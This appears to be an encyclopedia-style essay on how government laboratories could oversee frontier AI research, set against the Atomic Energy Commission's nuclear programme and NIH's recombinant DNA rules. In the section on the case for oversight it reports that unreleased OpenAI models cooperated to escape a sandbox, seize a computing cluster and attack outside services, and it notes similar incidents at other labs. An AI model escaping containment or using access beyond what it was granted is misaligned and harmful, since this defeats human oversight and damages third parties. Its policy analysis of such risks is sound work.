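# Government laboratories and the oversight of frontier AI research

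## What government laboratories are and how they could oversee AI research

A government laboratory is a research body that a state owns, funds or directs. Governments have used such bodies to design nuclear weapons, study dangerous pathogens and explore other planets. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that run on them. It has developed outside these laboratories, at private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which usually see a new danger before any government does. Researchers, campaign groups and members of the US Congress have therefore proposed ways for the state to examine companies' work earlier. Some proposals would have government laboratories write tests for companies to run, while others would move the research itself into government buildings.

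### How a frontier model reaches the public

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company's computers adjust over weeks or months of training until the model predicts text well. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. It tests versions along the way, and outsiders see almost none of this process unless the company shows them. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, officials had a direct view of earlier technologies that the US government helped to fund and develop, whereas private companies hold critical information about frontier AI.

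Before release, the company's own staff commonly use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The internal version can differ considerably from the product customers later get. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may give an internal model permissions that customers' copies lack, such as writing to experimental code or starting new training runs. Testing the public version, with its refusals and filters in place, is therefore not enough to establish how the internal version behaves.

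Outsiders can learn more about a model once it is released. Users report faults, researchers test the model, and journalists and competitors write about it whether or not the company wants them to. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, and regulators cannot find out on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do.

The law has begun to cover this stage, but only to a limited extent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. Later that year, California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act. As Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, both laws call for quarterly summaries of internal use and prompt incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither gives the state the underlying test data or any independent means of checking what a company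 reports. The European Union's code of practice asks for a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market, but relies mainly on a more general safety document for internal systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) still found outside oversight limited. It proposed that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible.

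### Kinds of government laboratory

An agency can run a laboratory itself, with civil servants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce, works this way. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Such bodies must follow government pay and hiring rules, which makes it hard for them to compete for AI researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, total pay for new PhDs at AI companies is often twice the cap for nearly all government workers, and for senior researchers it is five times the cap or more.

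Congress and the agencies have long been able to get around those rules by using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), research bodies that the government pays for and outside contractors run. Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply because the staff work for the contractor. An FFRDC may see government and company data, including proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor could not. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Each contract runs for up to five years, but agencies can renew it, and one laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.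 The sponsoring agency must have enough expertise of its own to judge the work, so the government would still need to hire people who understand AI.

The best-known government laboratories are the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of them, and the department runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (Anderson, *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*). Three of the contractor-run laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for them.

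A state-backed institute is a newer arrangement, in which a government sets up a research body for a single subject and recruits many of its staff from outside the civil service. The main example is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies their risks.

These bodies differ greatly in size. The 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Sandia, which does a much wider range of work than CAISI, spent $4.7 billion of that. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

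### The case for using them

The claim is that government laboratories would find some dangers in frontier AI earlier than companies do, and others that companies would miss. This rests partly on incentives. A company that discovers a serious danger in its own model may have to delay a product, while much of the harm from an undiscovered danger would fall on other people, so the company has commercial reasons to look less hard than the public would want. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the private sector lacks both the commercial incentives and the security expertise to manage risks to the nation.

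Competition makes this worse. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose own tests show that a new model has dangerous abilities. The company is unsure of its safeguards but deploys the model internally anyway, because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first. This scenario doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. In a letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies go further, accusing AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

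Some tests also require secret knowledge. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which facts that person would lack, and a good list of test questions would be a guide to those facts. Companies can't lawfully use classified material to write such a list on their own. CSET therefore recommends that CAISI and the national laboratories continue to use classified datasets to test models for chemical and biological risks. It cites the NNSA's testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks as a working partnership.

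Dangers can also appear before release. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), take over an OpenAI computing cluster and attack outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recounts the episode and adds that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. A check at release would have come too late to prevent any harm done before then. But the public knows about the July breakout because OpenAI disclosed it, so the episode is better evidence that danger can arise early than that companies hide it.

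Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human input, would make the period before a model's release matter more. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter stating that the companies were close to fully automating this work. IFP found empirical support for the trend toward automation but found its effect on the pace of progress unclear. Anthropic's measurements suggested that progress had sped up with its recent models, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If progress does speed up, a company's internal models could become much more capable than any the public has seen.

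Of these reasons, only the need for secret knowledge requires the state in particular, and it applies to a fairly narrow set of tests, chiefly for weapons and some kinds of cyberattack. The argument from incentives is a reason to use a tester with no stake in the product, and a private auditor might be enough. The danger before release is a reason to test early, but the tester need not be a government laboratory.

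There are also doubts about whether governments would do the job well:

- On expertise, CNAS itself describes the government as playing catch-up with a handful of companies.
- On speed, recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to establish, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, and a company can release several models in that time.
- On secrecy, outsiders cannot easily check a classified finding, a concern that the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* raises about Executive Order 14409, which leaves a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities to agencies' internal processes.
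- On conflict of interest, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives one body the tasks of testing American models and of guarding them against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.
- On concentration of power, a state that controlled the most capable models as well as the police and the army would be very hard for anyone else to check.

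### Five degrees of involvement

How serious each doubt is depends on how deeply the laboratory is involved. The table lists five levels of involvement, from lightest to heaviest.

| Degree | What the government sees | When it sees it | Whether it can stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Setting test methods | Only the results that companies report | After the company has run the tests | No |
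| 2. Testing before release | A finished or nearly finished model | Shortly before release | No, unless release needs its approval |
| 3. Testing and observing inside the company | Unreleased models, how staff use them, and the safeguards around them | During development and internal deployment | No, unless a law adds that power |
| 4. Hosted research | The work that scientists bring into the government's facility | From the day the work moves in | Yes, inside the facility |
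| 5. Government doing the research itself | Everything | Throughout | Yes |

Setting test methods can amount to more than advice. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the national laboratories, the standards agency NIST, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for biological laboratories. A company could still run the tests badly or choose which version of the model to test, and the laboratory would have little way of knowing.

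In pre-deployment testing, government staff test the model itself before its release. This is CAISI's main work with American companies, which take part under voluntary agreements. They see one version at one moment, and by then the company's employees may have been using the model for some time.

Testing and observation inside AI companies are usually compared to the oversight of nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, with live access to monitoring data. Wasil and colleagues propose placing auditors in AI companies in the same way, with privileged access to information that bears on security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. An embedded evaluator could have examined the OpenAI models before the July breakout, but might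 not have had the skill to notice anything wrong.

In hosted research, company or outside scientists work in a facility that the government secures and controls. The government can halt the work there because it controls the building and the computers, but a company that keeps a copy of its model elsewhere can carry on at that other site. IFP suggests a small step in this direction, in which government agencies and FFRDCs would agree on ways to protect model weights from theft and test those protections in a government facility. Putting private AI work next to nuclear weapons research carries its own security risk. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that such partnerships give attackers more ways in by spreading sensitive data across more organizations, some with weaker security than others.

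Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as wartime laboratories for the atomic bomb, so there is precedent for the government doing the research itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The government would then have full access to the research, but the argument from incentives would count against it. A state racing to build a system has its own reasons to avoid examining the system's flaws too closely, and no outside laboratory would remain to examine them.

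### Laboratories and regulators

Some government agencies both run tests and set binding rules. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI can test AI models but can't set binding rules for them. The functions that NIST lists for it include guidelines, voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, and none of them lets it block a model's release.

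The US government can nonetheless stop a model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the government, not for any technical or business reason. The power to halt a model and the ability to find out what is wrong with it can therefore be held by different bodies, and strengthening one does not in itself strengthen the other.

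People disagree about whether government laboratories should be joined to regulators. A company may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish it, but a laboratory without enforcement power sees only what the company agrees to show. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration might settle on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. By early December, Congress had before it three proposals to create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a testing regime and the power to block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that proposal would in effect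 put the administration's existing practice into law. The White House had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

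## Nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1974

The United States has never controlled a field of research more tightly than it did nuclear energy. From January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency led by five presidential appointees, owned the bomb laboratories and the nuclear material they used, and controlled the secret information they produced. After 1954 it also licensed private companies to build reactors, so it both ran laboratories and regulated industry until Congress broke it up in 1974. No government has had the access to AI research that the commission had to nuclear research.

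### What Congress reserved to the state

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all "fissionable material", which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission judged able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Nobody could build atomic weapons without the Commission's authorization, and the Commission had to get the President's consent at least once a year to produce them.

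The law was looser on research, and a scientist needed no license to study nuclear reactions. Congress told the Commission to fund work by universities and companies, run its own laboratories, and distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", so long as no applicant received enough for a weapon.

Other rules let the government see what private researchers were doing. Anyone who wanted fissionable material had to tell the Commission how they would use it, and the Commission had to take the material back if they used it differently or ignored safety standards. Commission inspectors could examine research and demand records. Anyone who invented something useful for making fissionable material or weapons generally had 60 days to send the Commission a complete description, unless a patent application already contained one. Contractors could not give an employee secret data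 until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had approved them.

Congress opened nuclear power to business in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Companies could own reactors under licenses lasting up to 40 years, but the government still owned the fuel for another decade. Research reactors needed licenses too, but Congress told the Commission to regulate them as lightly as safety and security allowed. The rules on making and holding weapons stayed much the same, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

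### Restricted Data

In 1946 Congress created Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear information. Information in this category is secret from the start and stays secret until an official releases it, whereas in most of government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (the new name for fissionable material), and on the use of that material to produce energy.

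The definition has no exception for people outside government. The Commission took it to cover ideas that private scientists developed without public money or official documents, a reading that lawyers call "born secret". A company physicist who devised a new method of enriching uranium could therefore hold a state secret without any contact with the government. Under the 1946 Act, passing on such data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States carried up to ten years in prison, and doing so with intent to cause that injury could carry the death penalty.

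Courts have never settled whether Congress can restrict people's own ideas in this way. In 1979, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

In 1954 Congress also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously and release whatever it could publish without undue risk. The Commission needed the Defense Department's agreement to release data that mainly concerned the military use of weapons, and the President settled disputes. Both Acts endorse the free exchange of ideas and criticism as essential to scientific progress. But only people with clearances could criticize secret work, and nearly all of them worked for the government or its contractors.

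### Two private ventures

The Commission applied these rules to private companies working on the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it and needs much less electricity than the Commission's enormous plants. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, reproduced his machine at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s under a Commission contract. In 1960 the Commission made further American work secret and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same with theirs. It allowed several American companies to continue at their own expense. In 1967 it ended their work because it feared the technology would spread, but continued its own program.

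That fear was reasonable. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb. But the designs came from a European program, where the Commission's power over American companies didn't apply.

KMS Fusion, a small company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to produce energy by firing lasers at pellets of fusion fuel. Its founder, Kip Siegel, had recruited Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had advised the Commission. The Commission's own scientists were working on laser fusion in secret because some of the physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, and the Commission treated Brueckner's ideas as Restricted Data. KMS could proceed only after signing a contract in 1971, under which it paid its own costs and accepted the Commission's security rules. On May 1, 1974, the company detected neutrons from a pellet that its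 laser had compressed, achieving this before government laboratories with much larger budgets. The fusion released far less energy than the laser had used.

The Commission learned of both ventures early, but it was also deciding whether to let outsiders compete with its own laboratories. If it had treated KMS as it treated the centrifuge companies, the 1974 result would have come later, from someone else.

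### Klaus Fuchs

The most damaging leak from the American program happened at Los Alamos before the Commission took over the laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British citizen, worked there from August 1944 to June 1946 as part of a British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

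Los Alamos had fences, guards and mail censors, but American officials had relied on British assurances about Klaus Fuchs. Scientists inside the fence discussed their work fairly freely because they had to understand each other's problems to build the bomb, so a well-placed physicist could learn a great deal. At least two other people there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

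It is hard to say whether spreading the work out would have helped. A single site is easier to guard than ten, and weaker security at any of the ten might have let a spy in. But when everything is in one place, one successful spy can take most of it. The FBI checks that Congress required in 1946 made it harder for someone like Fuchs to get in, though they did not limit what he could learn once inside.

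### A second weapons laboratory

Some people also worried that nuclear weapons design was concentrated at Los Alamos, and thought the laboratory needed a rival. Edward Teller, one of its leading physicists, believed that its director, Norris Bradbury, was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and left in 1951. He and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, pressed the Commission for a second weapons laboratory that could try ideas Los Alamos had dismissed and expose its mistakes. The Commission's General Advisory Committee, nine civilians chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, objected that the two laboratories would compete for scarce scientists. The Air Force supported Teller, and the Commission gave way. The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 under Herbert York.

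Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. In 1954 it tested a device named Koon, which also fizzled. The result showed that another device, already at the test site, would not work as intended, so the task force canceled that test (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*). The laboratory recovered and designed the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. Livermore and Los Alamos eventually began reviewing each other's designs, and they still do.

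The rivalry gave the government a second team that could understand the first team's work, which no outside critic could have done without a clearance. But the University of California ran both laboratories, the Commission paid for both, and the laboratories were competing over weapon designs. The joint military and civilian task force that carried out a Pacific test and the military's Pacific command were responsible for people downwind.

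### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, before Los Alamos opened, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the air. The explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the heat from that fusion might spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, who directed much of the project's physics, took the idea seriously. By the first test, in July 1945, calculations had persuaded the scientists that this would not happen, and some of them were joking about it. When James Conant, a senior leader of wartime science, saw the flash, he briefly thought the air had caught fire.

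Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air radiate energy away. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the burning dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react, whatever their speed. The energy losses still exceeded the gains, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The report then gave reasons why no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature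 and why, if one did, a further energy loss would stop the burning.

The three physicists wrote in the report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They were more guarded at the end of the report, where they could not exclude some more complicated form of burning and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They added that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still contaminate the atmosphere disastrously.

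This was good practice in several ways. People inside the project had raised the danger and made pessimistic assumptions wherever they lacked data. The report also came six years before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. But it came 13 months after the first atomic test, and one of its three authors was the hydrogen bomb's most determined advocate.

Outsiders had some influence too. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned before the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he was not a nuclear physicist, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, answered such fears that year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. After another outsider, H. C. Dudley, revived the question in 1975, two Livermore physicists,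 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the sea would require both 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

Los Alamos had the right answer, but the danger did not exist, and the laboratory's scientists could use physics to put an upper limit on it without an experiment. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how they would have handled a real danger that they could not limit in this way.

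### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was equivalent to about 15 million tons of TNT, while planners had expected about 6 million, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Dangerous fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. The fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

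The error in predicting where the debris would fall caused more of the damage than the error in predicting the size of the explosion, although people often blame all of it on the unexpected yield.

The designers at Los Alamos gave the task force a most likely yield for the Castle Bravo test and, at the request of the task force's scientists, a maximum. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein 2013) gives the maximum as 6 megatons. But Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message of February 18, 1954, with an upper limit high enough to include 15 megatons, which was to "be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the task force's scientists, had already assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay, and this may have saved lives.

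Even the best estimate of Castle Bravo's yield was badly wrong. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* attributes the error to a failure to realize how much the fuel would contribute to the explosion. The National Security Archive noted that the government was still keeping the full explanation secret in 2014.

The fallout forecast also had safety margins. Planners assumed that dangerous debris would fall for 12 hours, though experience suggested 6. They counted smaller particles than earlier studies had indicated was necessary and drew a wider danger zone. But they treated the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles across that stopped at the base of the stratosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere. They expected debris above that height to stay up until it was too weakly radioactive and too scattered to hurt anyone. Instead, the top of the cloud spread to about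 100 miles across within the stratosphere and dropped coarse, highly radioactive grains of coral over the islands.

The mistake went back to the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, Mike, in November 1952. Mike's yield was 10.4 megatons, yet the monitors could account for only about 5 percent of its debris. Some officers concluded that the stratosphere had trapped the rest. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the fallout had blown out over open sea, while the monitoring seems to have been only on islands.

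The planners had at least one warning, from Harold Plank, who had watched the Mike explosion from an aircraft. He reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the top of its cloud. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would be harmless by then, so they treated the matter as of no practical importance. When Commander Pate proposed relaxing the rule that winds must blow fallout away from inhabited islands, they refused to rely on the trapping theory, but their model of the cloud still left out its top.

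Pate also theorized that large explosions might set off typhoons. Scientists attacked the theory, the task force's commander withdrew the report containing it, and observers at the 1954 tests found no significant effect on the weather. The task force's internal criticism worked well in this case, but the task force was underrating a real danger at the same time.

Kunkle and Ristvet think the islanders would not have been safe even if the yield had been 6 megatons. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, and every test at Bikini that spring left measurable contamination on Rongelap.

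Historians disagree about how much blame the planners deserve. Wellerstein considers the disaster "utterly avoidable". Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Department, are more forgiving. They reject an Air Force officer's claim that scaling up data from a small Nevada test would have revealed the danger. Their reason is that Navy scientists had done that calculation months earlier and concluded that the inhabited islands would be safe.

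On that point they have the better evidence. But their history supports Wellerstein's larger criticism, since the planners knew they had not found most of Mike's debris and went ahead with another huge explosion anyway. Scientists could also have made the missing measurements. After Bravo, scientists quickly improvised an open-ocean survey and mapped the fallout from a 13.5-megaton test that May.

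The task force's analysts traced the fallout to the top of the cloud within about a week. But on March 31, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the press that the wind had shifted. Task force commanders told the Commission on April 9 that the winds had differed only slightly from the forecast, but the story of the shifting wind lasted for decades.

Strauss also claimed that the government had evacuated the islanders immediately, though it had taken about two days. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the Japanese doctors treating the fishermen what was in the ash. The test became an international scandal because the boat returned to port on March 14 with a sick crew, not because the Commission disclosed what had happened.

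### Promoting and regulating

Strauss was defending a program that his agency ran, and the Commission soon had the same conflict of interest over civilian reactors. In the 1954 Act, Congress told the Commission to encourage wide participation in nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. When licensing experimental reactors, the Commission was to favor projects likely to lead to major advances.

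The conflict showed within two years, in the Commission's handling of Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a group of companies applied to build near Detroit in 1956. The Commission's safety committee advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission kept this advice from the public and issued a construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor licenses. Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966 but caused no known harm outside the plant.

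Scientists at government laboratories sometimes found problems that the Commission did not want to hear about. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of Livermore argued that the official radiation limits would allow many thousands of extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received the permitted dose. The Commission disputed their figures, and both men said they faced retaliation. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated fewer deaths but agreed that the limits were unnecessarily high.

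In tests at the Commission's Idaho site around the end of 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a small model reactor. The Commission began long public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972. Engineers from Idaho and the Oak Ridge laboratory described their doubts at the hearings, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from raising those doubts.

Government laboratories had found hazards before anyone was killed, as their supporters would hope. The obstacle was the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories and had staked its reputation on nuclear power. Critics argued that no agency could judge reactors fairly while promoting them, and Congress came to agree.

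President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. It abolished the Commission and divided its work between regulatory and research bodies (EBSCO, *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian reactor licensing. The laboratories and the weapons program went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

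The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 separated promotion from regulation only for private reactors. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no general authority over the weapons laboratories, so the agency that owned them continued to oversee their safety. Any proposal to house AI research in those laboratories would have to deal with the same arrangement.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

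The Commission could follow private research partly because experimenters needed material it owned. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chips used to train models. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips may be easier to control than nuclear supplies. He writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a serious objection to the usual view that AI has no scarce input.

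But governments would start from a different position with AI, because private companies already own the chips and use them for ordinary business, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. As Belfield acknowledges, his case also weakens if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed or developers learn to spread training across many sites.

The state was also the only lawful customer for nuclear weapons. When Bravo's success made another Los Alamos design obsolete, the task force's scientists canceled the test of that device, which was already assembled and ready. The cancellation wasted a great deal of public money and disappointed people who had spent years on the device, but no company lost a product. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, so a government laboratory that stopped their work would delay sales and might help their competitors.

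The largest difference between nuclear research in 1946 and AI research today is where the expertise lies. In 1946 the government already employed most of the people who knew how to build a bomb, and Congress only had to transfer their laboratories from the Army to the Commission. AI expertise developed in companies. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three researchers affiliated with Los Alamos, argues that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defense establishment has a large enough AI effort to avoid strategic surprise. It contrasts this with most of the previous 80 years, when the United States was often first to make disruptive breakthroughs, and notes that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single computer costing $100 billion.

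## Recombinant DNA research and the government's own risk experiments

The Atomic Energy Commission owned the material that nuclear experimenters needed. The US government had no similar control over the biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, because their work needed only enzymes, common bacteria and a university laboratory. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, funded much of that work, and a group of its own scientists tested one of the dangers that people feared.

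### The pause and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA every time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

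The worry spread in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made splicing easy, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, though no law required them to comply. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry alongside their chromosome.

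About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had helped to call the pause, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was at first the only member of his panel to insist that nobody clone animal virus DNA until safer carriers existed. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the organizers' statement, which let most work resume with safeguards. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

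The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had very little evidence about the hazards. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, points out that they ruled out as too dangerous the experiments that could have supplied it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) noted that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and that the molecular biologists who built recombinant DNA did not generally do experiments of that kind. Biologists also could not build a career on showing that cloning a gene had been harmless, as they could on the cloning itself.

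### Matching containment to risk

NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976, which applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from that day (NIH, 1976). The guidelines followed Asilomar's main principle of matching the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. Since the estimates were largely guesses, the guidelines started strict and could be relaxed later.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the sort built for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment depended on the bacteria used. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. EK2 meant a version weakened so that no more than one in 100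 million copies of a genetic marker would survive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals. Each experiment needed a level on both scales, so that one barrier would remain if the other failed.

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
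| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so work with primate or animal virus DNA had to take place in one of the few P4 laboratories. Scientists could lower the required containment level by producing evidence. For example, a researcher who had cloned a piece of animal virus DNA and shown it to be free of harmful genes could continue at P3. Some experiments were prohibited at every level, including cloning DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for powerful toxins, and releasing recombinant organisms outdoors.

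Much of the enforcement was local. The scientist in charge estimated the hazard. A biohazard committee (later called a biosafety committee) at the scientist's institution inspected the laboratory and certified that it met the required level. NIH's grant reviewers then checked the estimate along with the science. The committees knew their laboratories well, but they belonged to institutions that wanted the grants.

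Some towns wanted their own oversight of the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to hold off on P3 research while a board of eight citizens reviewed it. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the city council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's.

### Could bacteria spread a tumor virus?

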